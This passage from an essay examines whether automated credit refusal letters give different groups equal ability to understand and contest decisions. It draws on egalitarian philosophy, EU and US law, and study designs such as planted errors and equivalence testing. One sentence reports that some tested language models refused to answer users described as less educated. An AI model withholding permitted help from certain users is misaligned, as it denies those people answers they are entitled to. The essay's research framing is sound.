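Another solution is to change whom the condition compares. Conditional invariance compares people who are alike in the features relevant to the decision. First language has no bearing on whether someone will repay a loan, but it does matter for explaining the refusal. If the condition compared people with the same finances and the same communication needs, Spanish speakers would get the same letter whichever group they belonged to, as would English speakers. The two groups could still receive different mixtures of letters. This seems the better solution because it lets content vary too, provided people with the same needs get the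 same content. The list of needs would require scrutiny, since a lender could use it to disguise group differences.

### Tailoring by group, by need and by choice

Suppose 200 of 1,000 people in Paul's group and 600 of 1,000 in Ruth's group do better with a plain letter, while everyone else does better with a detailed one. The table shows how many people would get the wrong version under different policies.

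| How the bank chooses | Paul's group | Ruth's group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed letter for everyone | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| By group: plain letter for all of Ruth's group | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| By need: an assessment that is wrong for 10% of people | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| By choice: half of those who need the plain letter request it | 100 | 300 | 400 |

Tailoring by group improves on a uniform letter here, but it gives 400 people in Ruth's group a letter better suited to the group's other members. It also doesn't help the 200 people in Paul's group who need it. And a lender may not know which group an applicant belongs to. Regulation B, the US regulation on equal credit opportunity, generally prohibits lenders from asking applicants about their race, religion or national origin, with exceptions such as monitoring mortgage lending.

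Even an accurate assessment may be insulting. *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, criticises theories of justice that compensate people for being born with fewer advantages. Anderson imagines a "State Equality Board" sending letters with the compensation cheques. One tells the "stupid and untalented" that more productive citizens will share their wealth with them because nobody values what they have to offer. She argues that even without the letters, the policy would still rest on pity for people it treats as inferior. She also objects to making people display evidence of their inferiority to get help.

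She criticises a theory of compensation, not the wording of refusal letters, and offering a Spanish speaker a letter in Spanish implies nothing about anyone's worth. But the objection applies to a bank that simplifies a letter because it assumes that people of a certain race or from a certain neighbourhood cannot follow a detailed one. It also applies to some individual assessments, such as requiring applicants to prove that they read badly before they can get a plain letter.

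A bank could instead infer each person's needs from their application, but applicants would not know it had done so and could not correct its mistakes. An assessment meant to help people can also leave them with less help. For example, the language models that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested refused to answer some users described as less educated.

If recipients choose their explanation, a bank does not have to guess what they need or pry into their circumstances. But people may not know what they are missing, and those who overestimate their understanding have no reason to ask for help, so the default matters. If the plain letter comes first and the details are on the next page, people who need the plain version get it without having to ask or admit to a difficulty. For needs that a standard letter cannot meet, such as a translation or a phone call, the bank can ask every applicant about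 them before making a decision.

Tailoring can also be used to manipulate people. Suppose the bank tries several letters and finds that people in Ruth's group complain least after a friendly one that begins with advice about savings. If the bank adopts this letter because it reduces complaints, it has tailored the explanation to its own interests without saying anything false. Mudd and Bobadilla point out that people who have had little chance to learn how to find and check information are easier to mislead. These people may also receive the most heavily tailored letters, and they are unlikely to see anyone else's.

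Everyone should therefore be able to get the full set of facts on request, and the lender should keep every version of the explanation it sends so that an auditor can compare them. The lender should choose between versions by testing whether people can find errors, rather than by counting complaints or asking how satisfied people are.

### Three letters

A bank needs a way to decide which letters are better, whether or not the rules let it tailor them. Suppose it must send everyone the same letter and has three to choose from.

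| Letter | Paul's group understands | Ruth's group understands | Ability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| C | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

Someone who cared only about equal ability would choose letter B, although both groups understand it less well than letter A. Someone concerned about the group that understands less would choose letter C, as would someone who wanted at least 60% of each group to understand. Both groups understand letter C best, but it has the largest gap between them, so a regulator who ranked the letters by that gap alone would put it last.

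This example is a reason not to make equality the only aim, but it does not help to choose between the alternatives, because anyone who values understanding would favour letter C. Suppose there is also a letter D, which 70% of Paul's group and 65% of Ruth's group understand. D is better for Ruth's group and has a much smaller gap between the groups. C is better for Paul's group and, if the groups are the same size, for the average recipient (75% against 67.5%). Both letters would meet a minimum of 60%, but only D would meet a minimum of 65%.

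### The levelling-down objection

The problem with letter B is an instance of a well-known objection to egalitarianism, which Parfit (1995) calls the Levelling Down Objection in *Equality or Priority?*. People who believe that it is bad in itself if some are worse off than others must accept that removing an inequality always makes things better in one way, even if it benefits nobody. They must then accept that it would be better in one way to blind everyone who can see, without helping anyone who cannot. The objection is that this would not be better in any way, and neither would replacing letter A with letter B.

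Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they can hold that letter B is worse overall. Parfit (2012) replies that this does not answer the objection, which is that the equality achieved by letter B has no value at all. A moral theory can reach the right overall verdict and still be implausible about which facts make an outcome better or worse.

Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist this objection, which seems to assume that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone. He points out that many people reject this assumption when they think it bad for the wicked to flourish more than the good, even if making the wicked worse off would benefit nobody. His argument shows that the egalitarian position is coherent, but it gives a bank little reason to send a letter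 that fewer people understand.

Egalitarians who hold what Parfit calls the deontic view avoid the objection. They think inequality matters when it results from wrongdoing, such as denying some people their share of something that others receive. They may want to remove an inequality only if doing so helps those who are worse off. Such an egalitarian might object to letter A because the bank wrote it with Paul's group in mind, yet see nothing good in letter B.

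This view suits refusal letters because it concerns what institutions owe people, but it also gives the bank a possible defence. Parfit imagines someone about to share out resources equally when a gust of wind scatters them unequally. If equal shares matter only because they prevent favouritism, there is no reason to correct the result, since nobody favoured anyone. A bank might similarly argue that it did not cause the difference in how well people read English. But the bank chose the letter, and if it keeps using the letter after a test has revealed the gap, it is choosing to do so.

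### Priority and sufficiency

Parfit contrasts egalitarianism with the Priority View, which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He compares this to people at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe because the air is thin and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. On this view, Ruth's inability to find the error in her file matters because of what it does to her, and it would matter just as much if Paul could not find his either.

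The Priority View concerns people rather than groups. With 1,000 people in each group, letter C leaves 100 people in Paul's group and 400 in Ruth's unable to understand it, or 500 in total, while letter D leaves 300 and 350, or 650 in total. A person in Paul's group who cannot understand the letter is, in that respect, as badly off as a person in Ruth's who cannot. The Priority View therefore favours letter C unless members of Ruth's group are worse off in other ways. Even then, letter D would be understood by only 50 more people in Ruth's group and by 200 fewer in Paul's, so benefits to Ruth's group would have to count more than four times as much for letter D to be better. Parfit accepts that the view does not specify the weights and leaves them to judgement.

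In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that it matters whether each person has enough, not whether everyone has the same. Suppose ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. If everyone got four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. Similarly, someone who understands most of a decision letter but cannot tell where to report an error may be no more able to contest the decision than someone who understands none of the letter.

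Sufficiency also applies to individuals. Frankfurt's argument therefore doesn't quite support a rule that 60% of each group must understand the explanation, because that rule accepts that 40% will not have enough. The rule is better seen as a practical target that a regulator could raise over time. Mudd and Bobadilla, who also defend a minimum, hold that justice advances as more people reach it. By that standard, letter C is better than letter D, because 150 more people understand it. But they also allow that an injustice may be worse when it befalls some people and not others, since this can help create unequal relationships.

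A minimum is hard to set, and it allows any difference above it. If it is enough for 60% of one group to understand a letter, the letter is acceptable even if 99% of another group understands it. Popoola and Sheppard are inconsistent about which standard they want. They call on regulators to require evidence that different groups can understand and act on explanations equally well, but they also refer to an "acceptable epistemic access floor" that varies with the regulations in each field.

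### When a gap harms the people behind

Egalitarians have a stronger reply when one person's ability reduces another's chances. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 100 people in each group, and everyone who understands the letter complains. The bank has enough staff to review only 60 complaints, which it picks at random and resolves correctly.

| Letter | Complaints, Paul's group | Complaints, Ruth's group | Corrected, Paul's group | Corrected, Ruth's group |
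|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 90 | 60 | 36 | 24 |

Letter C leads to more complaints from Ruth's group, but fewer of its members get their decisions corrected because they compete with more people from Paul's group. Letter B is better for Ruth's group, so the levelling-down objection does not apply. It also doesn't reduce the total number of corrections, since the bank corrects 60 errors either way.

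This argument depends on the shortage of reviewers. If the bank could review 150 complaints, letter C would lead to 90 corrections in Paul's group and 60 in Ruth's, and both groups would be better off than with letter B. Hiring more reviewers is better than writing a worse letter. But institutions often have limited staff, and some things people apply for, such as jobs and public housing, are also scarce. In these cases, a regulator needs to look at the ability gap as well as the minimum.

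Inequality can also affect people's standing. Anderson holds that the point of equality is to end relationships in which some people dominate or demean others, rather than to give everyone the same amount of something. In her view, people stand as equals in a discussion only if they are entitled to take part, others listen respectfully and respond to their arguments, and nobody has to "bow and scrape" to get a hearing. By this standard, there was a problem even though the Salvadoran woman whom Karusala and colleagues interviewed won her housing appeal, because she felt she should not trouble anyone with another.

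Equal standing does not generally require equal ability. Anderson argues that people are entitled to effective access to whatever level of ability they need to function as equals. In the United States, that includes being able to read English but not to interpret obscure literary theory. Some things must still be equal, and her example is the number of votes each citizen has.

Contesting a decision involves a right that should be equal and a skill that only needs to reach a minimum. The right to a review is like a vote, so everyone should have the same deadline, access to a reviewer and presumption of honesty. The skill needed to use this right is more like literacy. Ruth does not need to argue as well as Paul's sister, provided she can find the error, report it and get a proper answer. But if the bank listens only to people who write as well as accountants, the minimum she needs rises with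 everyone else's ability, and it becomes hard to distinguish a minimum from equal ability.

For a car loan from a bank with enough reviewers, then, setting a minimum ability for each task and giving priority to people below it is more defensible than requiring equal ability. The case for equal ability is strongest where people compete for reviews or for the benefit itself, and where institutions take people less seriously because they are less able to do these tasks.

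### What the law requires

Laws on explanations mostly set minimums. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. When such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues think the right to express a view supports letting people submit evidence the model never considered. They also note that the EU Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in a 2023 case about credit scoring.

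Article 15 is the firmer basis for a right to an explanation, because it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Popoola and Sheppard write that Article 22 establishes the right, but its text does not mention it. The Court clarified Article 15 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an account of how far different data would have changed the result might be. Such an account resembles a counterfactual explanation.

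The Court reasoned that people need this information to contest decisions. It therefore judged explanations by what people can do with them, as the equal-ability view does, but it did not require equal ability. Under guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities, information is intelligible if an average member of the intended audience would understand it. Letter A might meet that standard even though 45% of Ruth's group does not understand it.

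Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a decision that seriously affects them relies on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used for credit scoring and recruitment. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that people make with the help of AI, as well as fully automated ones. It is a minimum, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on which systems count as high-risk, so people may find it hard to rely on before those dates.

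In the United States, Regulation B requires the principal reasons in a refusal letter to be specific, so lenders cannot tell applicants only that they failed to reach the qualifying score. Lenders may write in other languages if they provide an English version on request, but the regulation does not require them to use other languages or to check whether anyone understands the reasons. It also prohibits lenders from treating applicants less favourably because of traits such as race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. A lender that deliberately sent clearer letters to one race would break this rule. The case is harder when everyone gets the same letter but one group understands it less well, because the lender has not treated that group differently.

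The closest legal counterpart to equal ability comes from disability law. A regulation under the Americans with Disabilities Act requires state and local governments to make their communications with disabled people "as effective as communications with others". The standard therefore compares how well communication works for disabled people and for others. Agencies are expected to tailor their communications, for example through Braille, large print or sign-language interpreters, and must give primary consideration to the kind of help the person requests. They can refuse if the burden would be undue. The rule would help a blind applicant for public housing but not Ruth, whose difficulty is with English and whose letter comes from a private bank.

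## How to test whether an explanation gives equal ability

To check whether explanations are fair, Popoola and Sheppard recommend a six-step audit, of which only the last step involves people:

1. Compare approval and error rates between groups.
2. Compare the groups' feature attributions.
3. Flip the protected trait in each file and measure how much the attributions change.
4. Compare the average cost of recourse.
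5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on later data, because the economy and the applicants change.
6. Test people from the affected groups on whether they can identify the main reason for a decision and know how to contest it, and ask how fair they think it is.

Popoola and Sheppard call the first four steps the minimum for any deployment and recommend the last two for high-stakes decisions under regulatory scrutiny. Software can carry out the first four, so a lender could complete the minimum audit without showing its letter to anyone.

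The three-sentence description of step 6 does not specify how many people to test, what to ask them or how large a gap matters. It also leaves out whether people can act on the advice, since the recourse costs in step 4 come from software. Popoola and Sheppard want large-scale tests that don't require people to evaluate every decision, and they expect these to be hard to develop. But a bank builds thousands of letters from one template, so a study can test the template on a sample of cases.

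### A study with planted errors

Suppose a regulator wants to test the letter that Ruth's bank sends. Online panels are a quick way to find participants, but they miss people who rarely use computers and probably include few who struggle to read. The regulator could also recruit through libraries, advice centres and the bank's list of refused applicants.

Studies of explanations can be small. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested 48 people from an online platform on parole decisions. It compared the same people with and without explanations, which takes fewer participants than comparing groups. If a study of letters compared two groups of 24 people, its estimate of the ability gap between them could easily be off by 26 percentage points in either direction.

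The regulator can assign letters at random within each protected group, though it cannot assign people to the groups. Some people would get the current letter, some a revised one and some a refusal with no explanation, to show what people can do without one. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes this "parallel" design from a "crossover", in which each person gets every version in some order. A crossover needs fewer people, but what they learn from one version may help them with the next.

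Each participant would receive a folder for each of several invented applicants, containing bank statements, payslips, the bank's file and its letter. To score how well participants contest decisions, the researchers need to know which decisions are wrong, so they would plant the errors themselves. They could base these on the three grounds for reversal that Freiesleben and colleagues accept. The first is a wrong entry, so the file could list $9,000 of debt when the statements show $5,000. The second is neglected evidence, so the folder could contain a signed contract for a better-paid job that the file does not mention. The third, disagreement between equally good models, is harder to plant because participants cannot discover it unless the bank discloses it.

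Using invented applicants makes the task the same for everyone, but also easier than in real life, because the correct figure is in the folder, whereas Ruth would have to remember what she had repaid. The researchers could ask some participants to bring their own records and plant an error in a mock file about them. This would be more realistic, but the difficulty would vary with each person's finances.

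Understanding, contesting and acting need separate scores:

- Understanding: participants name the main reason for the refusal and answer other questions about the letter, including some that it cannot answer, because people often read too much into attributions.
- Contesting: participants decide whether to challenge the refusal, and if so, identify the wrong entry and the right office.
- Acting: participants choose a change that would lead to approval, and the researchers work out whether they could make it within a year on their own income and rent.

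Huang and Grote point out that when an employee makes the final decision with a model's advice, a recipient who wants to contest the decision also needs to understand how the employee used that advice. The test should therefore include a question about who made the decision.

Choosing a change that would work and being able to afford it are worth reporting separately. Suppose 80% of each group choose a change that would work but, of those who do, only 60% in group A and 30% in group B can afford to make it. Then 48% of group A and 24% of group B can act on the letter. The groups understood the advice equally well, so simpler wording would not close this gap, although a cheaper route to approval might.

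To measure how much help matters, researchers could test some participants alone and let others bring a relative or use a chatbot, as they might at home. In an unsupervised online study, some of those tested alone may paste the letter into a chatbot anyway, so their scores would partly measure the chatbot's ability.

### Why the contesting rate misleads

If Popoola and Sheppard's "contestation rate" means the share of decisions that people challenge, two groups can have the same rate even when one is much better at finding errors.

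| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions challenged | 14 of 20 (70%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Right decisions challenged | 16 of 80 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All decisions challenged | 30 of 100 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

Both groups contest 30% of decisions, but group B is as likely to contest a correct decision as a wrong one, which is no better than choosing at random.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with tests of how well people work with AI, recommends scoring error-checking with signal detection theory. This theory separates how well people distinguish errors from correct cases (sensitivity, d′) from how much evidence they want before they object (the criterion, c). If H is the share of wrong decisions that people challenge, FA is the share of right decisions that they challenge, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard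 bell curve, then

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA) and c = −½[Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(FA)].

Group A has a sensitivity of 1.37, and group B has 0. A third group that challenged 50% of wrong decisions and 9% of right ones would have a sensitivity of 1.34, almost the same as group A's, but a criterion of 0.67 compared with group A's 0.16. Its members would recognise errors about as well as group A but be more reluctant to object. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the usual measures of accuracy and reliance on AI do not reveal such differences in threshold. A clearer letter might help group B, while the third group may need a cheaper or safer way to complain.

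Reluctance can be reasonable. Suppose that correcting an error is worth 900 dollars to a recipient, that every justified challenge succeeds, and that a challenge takes 100 dollars' worth of time. The theory recommends a challenge when the evidence is at least β times as likely to appear if the decision is wrong as if it is right, where

β = (chance the decision is right ÷ chance it is wrong) × (loss from a needless challenge ÷ net gain from a justified one).

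If 20% of decisions are wrong and a challenge costs 100 dollars, β is 4 × 100/800, or 0.5. For someone who has to take unpaid leave, which raises the cost to 300 dollars, β is 4 × 300/600, or 2. This person should demand evidence four times as strong before objecting, even if they understand the letter perfectly. A study in which challenging costs nothing would not detect this difference.

Scoring individuals this way requires a correction. If someone sees four wrong decisions and challenges all of them, H is 100% and the formula gives an infinite sensitivity. The standard correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of wrong decisions, so H becomes 4.5/5, or 90%. False alarms need the same correction.

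Planting errors also reduces the number of people a study needs. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many patients are needed to check whether a medical model detects a condition equally well in two groups. The check needs 600 patients when half have the condition, but about 30,700 when 1% do. Errors in real decisions may be similarly rare, but researchers can plant an error in half of the folders.

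### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

Suppose the regulator tests 100 people in each group, and 70% of group A and 62% of group B identify the main reason for the refusal. The observed gap is 8 points, and its 95% confidence interval is

0.08 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.62 × 0.38/100),

or about −5 to +21 points. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. The bank might announce that both groups understand its letter equally well, but the data are also compatible with a gap of 20 points.

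Watson and colleagues describe this mistake as a persistent problem in comparisons between groups. It also makes small studies more likely to conclude that groups are equal. If the true shares were 70% and 60%, a study with 100 people per group would find no significant difference about two thirds of the time. Huang and Hooker (2026) point out in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that large samples have the opposite problem, because even a trivial gap becomes significant. With 10,000 people per group, for example, a gap between 70% and 68% would be significant.

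A larger sample cannot prove perfect equality. As *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, the only way to confirm a difference of exactly zero is to test everyone and find none. But a study can show that the gap is smaller than some amount that matters.

### Testing for equivalence

In an equivalence test, the regulator chooses the largest acceptable gap, known as the margin. The letter passes only if the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. With a margin of 10 points, the 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie entirely between −10 and +10. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error.

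The study with 100 people per group could not have passed. Even if exactly 70% of both groups had answered correctly, the 90% interval would have been −10.7 to +10.7. If both groups truly score 70%, the number of people needed per group for an 80% chance of passing is

n = 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.10² ≈ 360.

The value 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk of passing an unequal letter, and 1.282 to the 20% risk of failing an equal one, split between the two directions. With 360 people per group, the interval extends about 5.6 points on either side of the observed gap, so the letter passes if that gap is below 4.4 points.

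Other requirements change the number considerably. The table keeps the 5% significance level and the 80% chance of passing.

| What the study has to show | True shares | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Gap under 10 points | 70% and 70% | 360 |
| Gap under 10 points | 70% and 67% | 545 |
| Gap under 10 points on all three tasks, if results are independent | 70% and 70% on each | 500 |
| Gap under 5 points | 70% and 70% | 1,440 |
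| At least 60% of a group succeeds | 70% | 140 |

The last row shows that testing whether every group meets a minimum takes far fewer people than testing whether groups are equal, because each group's result only has to clear a fixed standard. All these figures count people rather than answers. Ten answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of ten people, because someone who misreads the first letter will probably misread the others.

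Huang and Hooker propose three verdicts for price audits: pass, fail and insufficient information. If these verdicts were applied to letters with a 10-point margin, a pass would require the whole interval to be inside the margin, and a fail would require it to be entirely outside. The table compares these verdicts with an ordinary significance test.

| People per group | Shares who understand | 90% interval for the gap | Significant difference? | Equivalence verdict |
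|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% and 62% | −3 to +19 | No | Insufficient information |
| 360 | 71% and 69% | −4 to +8 | No | Pass |
| 5,000 | 70% and 67% | +1 to +5 | Yes | Pass |
| 360 | 75% and 57% | +12 to +24 | Yes | Fail |

This puts the burden of proof on the bank, which can no longer benefit from testing too few people. It can still benefit from a generous margin, so someone else should set it before the study begins. Watson and colleagues consider the choice of margin an ethical decision. As an illustration, they use the "four-fifths rule" from US employment law, which treats two rates as similar if their ratio is from 0.80 to 1.25, but they warn against adopting it automatically. Under this rule, a model that finds 95 of 100 cancers in one group and 76 of 100 in another would count as performing similarly for both, because the ratio is exactly 0.80.

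Ratios also depend on whether researchers count successes or failures. If 70% of one group and 60% of another understand a letter, the ratio is 0.86, which is within the limits. But the ratio of those who do not understand it, 40% to 30%, is 1.33, which is outside the limits. A margin in percentage points avoids this problem and is easier to interpret. If the bank wrongly refuses 1,000 people in each group, a 10-point gap in the ability to contest means that 100 more people in one group cannot contest the decision.

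A bank that wants to show that its revised letter narrows the gap needs a larger study. There are four cells, one for each combination of group and letter, and the result is the gap with one letter minus the gap with the other. If about 70% of people succeed in each cell, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change at the 5% level requires

n = 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.10² ≈ 660

people in each cell, or 2,640 in total. A pilot with 50 people per cell can reveal confusing sentences, but it says almost nothing about whether the new letter is fairer.

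### Whether the questions work alike

A gap in test scores may come from the questions rather than the letter. Suppose a letter refers to "late payments" but the test asks about "arrears". Some people whose first language is not English may understand the letter and still get the question wrong.

Researchers call a test measurement invariant if people with the same ability have the same chance of giving each answer, whatever their group:

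P(answer | ability, group) = P(answer | ability).

Testers can check individual questions by comparing people from different groups who have similar ability, usually estimated from the rest of the test. For example, if among people who got six of the other nine questions right, 80% of group A and 50% of group B answer the "arrears" question correctly, that question deserves a closer look. This pattern is called differential item functioning.

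Removing every such question would be a mistake, however. Group B might do unusually badly on the question of where to report an error because the letter explains this confusingly. Deleting that question would hide the gap the study is meant to find. The check also fails if every question has the same fault, such as difficult English, because no single question will stand out. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the letter as the bank sends it but asking the questions aloud in each participant's preferred language.

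Lünich and Keller checked that their questions worked the same way for students who saw different decision trees, but they do not report checking this across social groups. The result of such a check is hard to predict, as two questionnaires on related topics show. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) found that its questions worked the same way across gender, subject and whether students were the first in their family at university. *Validation of the AI literacy questionnaire for Chinese pre-service teachers* could not establish this for men and women. Only 75 men took part, so the researchers could not tell whether the questions or the small sample was the cause.

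*Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* is a closer model for testing how well people contest decisions. It describes a test for people who make decisions with AI advice at work, and part of the test is detecting the AI's errors. The researchers ran preliminary checks of whether it worked the same way for 427 men and 348 women. People who receive refusal letters would need a separate test, because finding an error in one's own file is a different task.

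### Small groups and differences in education

Testing for gaps between combinations of traits, such as race and sex together, quickly requires many participants. Three racial groups, two sexes, two age bands and disability status make 24 combinations, which would require 8,640 people with 360 in each. There would be 276 pairs to compare, and even if every group were equally able, significance tests at the 5% level would flag about 14 of them by chance without correction for multiple comparisons.

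Researchers who rely on existing data often have far fewer people than this. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, split its patients into 78 groups. The median group had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. The audit's formula for the smallest detectable difference shows what these numbers would mean for a study of letters. If about 70% of people understand a letter, comparing two groups of n people gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of

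2.8 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3/n).

That is about 10 points for groups of 308 and 33 points for groups of 30. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. For example, if 70% of all recipients understand a letter, there is a 9% chance that neither person in a group of two will understand it, which is above the usual 5% limit.

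The regulator can recruit more people from small groups that are likely to have difficulties, and should choose these groups before seeing the results. If a group's sample is still too small, interviews can show where people get stuck. The report should then give the verdict as "insufficient information", because finding no gap among 30 people is no evidence that the letter works for them.

Researchers must also decide whether to adjust for education. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) notes that a test question could appear to work differently for men and women because they chose different subjects. The study still left subject and degree level out of its analysis because both were only weakly related to gender in its sample.

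For letters, both figures are useful. Epistemic fairness concerns the gap between whole groups, but comparing people with the same education helps to explain it. If a 10-point gap disappears in that comparison, the letter probably takes too much education to understand. If it stays at 10 points, researchers need to look for other causes, such as language or unfamiliarity with credit agencies.

Huang and Hooker argue that choosing a fairness criterion involves a moral commitment. Their main test compared car insurance premiums in minority and white areas of Illinois with comparable risk. All 34 insurers failed, charging between $34 and $158 more a year in minority areas. Adjusting for risk is reasonable because risk affects what an insurer has to pay out. A test of explanations should not adjust for education in the same way, because a bank owes recipients a usable letter whatever their education.

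### Real appeals and simulated recipients

People may behave differently in a study than when they receive a real refusal. In a study, they are paying attention, they have the documents in front of them, and nobody can retaliate if they object. The regulator should therefore compare the study's results with what happens after real refusals at the bank.

Auditors could review a random sample of past refusals, identify the wrong ones and find out how many of the people affected had complained. Counting appeals alone is not enough, because the count does not show how many people had an error to contest. If 5% of refusals are wrong, auditors would need to review about 7,200 per group to find 360 errors in each. The bank would also have to correct the errors the auditors found.

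The bank can also send real applicants one of two lawful letters, chosen at random, and compare how many justified reversals each version leads to. If, in the study, 60% of each group can find an error, but 30% of wrongly refused people in one group and 10% in the other complain to the bank, the letter is probably not the main cause of the difference. Fear, lack of time or the way staff treat callers are more likely explanations.

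Language models would be a much cheaper source of answers. A researcher could ask a model to read the letter as a 60-year-old who left school at 15, then do the same for thousands of other invented recipients. But the researcher would still have to test real people to know how closely the model's answers match theirs. Adding simulated recipients would narrow the confidence interval without correcting any bias in the model's answers.

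*Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, provides some evidence for this concern. In its example, a personality test did not measure the same thing in language models as in people. A comprehension score may therefore not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. Models may be more useful for preparing a study. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) uses them to predict which test questions will work differently across groups, which could help researchers fix faulty questions before recruiting anyone.

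A study may find that many people cannot use an explanation, however well the institution presents it. Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025), in *Am I Being Treated Fairly?*, argue that people have an "epistemic right" to information that lets them check and contest decisions. They propose giving recipients explanations, measures of fairness and access to an independent mediator, but concede that the explanations and measures may remain too complex for non-experts, even with simplified tools. Of the 11 methods they list for checking fairness with counterfactuals, they describe only two as useful to users or non-experts. The same kind of study could test whether recipients can use such tools, and whether a mediator helps those who cannot.

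### Deficits and inequality indices

An ability gap compares two groups and ignores differences within them. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) proposes measures that can also cover individuals. It starts with a deficit, |I* − I|, where I* is the ideal condition and I is the actual one. It then uses indices from economics that summarise how unevenly something is distributed.

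Their examples concern credibility and attention on online platforms, but the method could also apply to explanations. They distinguish the distribution of a resource from the distribution of the opportunities that a system's output creates for people, given their characteristics. For refusal letters, this is close to the difference between comparing explanations and comparing what recipients can do with them. Planted errors also provide a clear ideal, which is to find all of them. If a participant finds six of ten planted errors, the deficit is four.

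The invented example below shows how the measures can give conflicting results. Each participant tries to find ten planted errors, and the two groups are the same size. With letter E, half of each group find all ten errors and the other half find two. With letter F, everyone in group A finds seven and everyone in group B finds five.

| Measure | Letter E | Letter F |
|---|---|---|
| Average deficit | 4 | 4 |
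| Gap between group averages | 0 | 2 |
| Gini index (0 means equal) | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Jain index (1 means equal) | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Atkinson index, with inequality aversion of 1 (0 means equal) | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Top fifth's total ÷ bottom fifth's total | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Dissimilarity index (0 means the groups have the same distribution) | 0 | 1 |

The Gini index measures the average difference between two people relative to the mean, the Jain index measures how evenly the results are spread, and the Atkinson index gives extra weight to people with low scores. Letter F is more equal by all three, and by the ratio between the top and bottom fifths, while letter E is more equal by the gap between group averages and the dissimilarity index. Someone who cares about equality between individuals could therefore choose a different letter from someone who cares about equality between groups, even with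 the same data.

Quaresmini and colleagues found a similar conflict in a simulation of 100 users in two groups. Overall inequality in attention rose more when the platform repeatedly boosted a random half of the users than when it boosted one whole group, but boosting one group separated the two groups more. They conclude that auditors should combine several indices.

The indices have weaknesses when used to test letters. The dissimilarity index is 1 for letter F because the groups' scores do not overlap, and it would still be 1 if group A found ten errors and group B found none. If everyone found half as many errors, the letter would be much worse, but the Gini index would not change, while the average deficit would show the decline.

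Most of the overall indices also add little when a task has only two outcomes. If 60% of people can report an error to the right office and 40% cannot, the Gini index is 0.40 and the Jain index is 0.60, which are the same two shares. The indices are more useful for graded scores, such as the number of errors found. Quaresmini and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on whether the score measures what matters, and they leave groups that combine several traits to future work. A regulator would probably learn most from each group's success rate on each task, the gap between the groups with its interval, and one measure of how the worst-off individuals do.

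### Results that would count for or against each view

A study of one letter could show whether that letter meets the equal-ability standard. To compare the standards, researchers would need to test letters from many models, including some whose attributions differ between groups and some whose attributions match.

| Finding | Counts for | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| When attributions match, ability is nearly always equal too | Attribution parity as a cheap substitute for testing people | The need for a separate test of ability |
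| When attributions match, large ability gaps are still common | Testing ability directly | Attribution parity as a sufficient standard |
| Groups with different attributions are often equally able | Treating parity and ability as separate requirements | The claim that epistemic fairness requires attribution parity |
| Revised letters narrow the gap by helping the group that does worse | Using equal ability as a standard for explanations | The claim that explanations are the wrong place to intervene |
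| Better letters change little, but file checks or free advisers correct many more errors | The critics who would equalise something else | Concentrating on explanations |

These findings could support or weaken the factual claims behind each view, but not every reason for holding it. Someone who thinks a bank wrongs Ruth by counting her debts more heavily than Paul's can still object even if both understand their letters perfectly. Someone who thinks institutions owe people only a minimum would not object to a large gap in ability, provided both groups reached that minimum.

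Testing the critics' proposals requires measuring how many wrong decisions remain in each group, rather than only the ability gap. If the bank corrected most of its errors before sending any letters, far fewer people would remain wrongly refused, but the gap in what people can do with the letter might not change.
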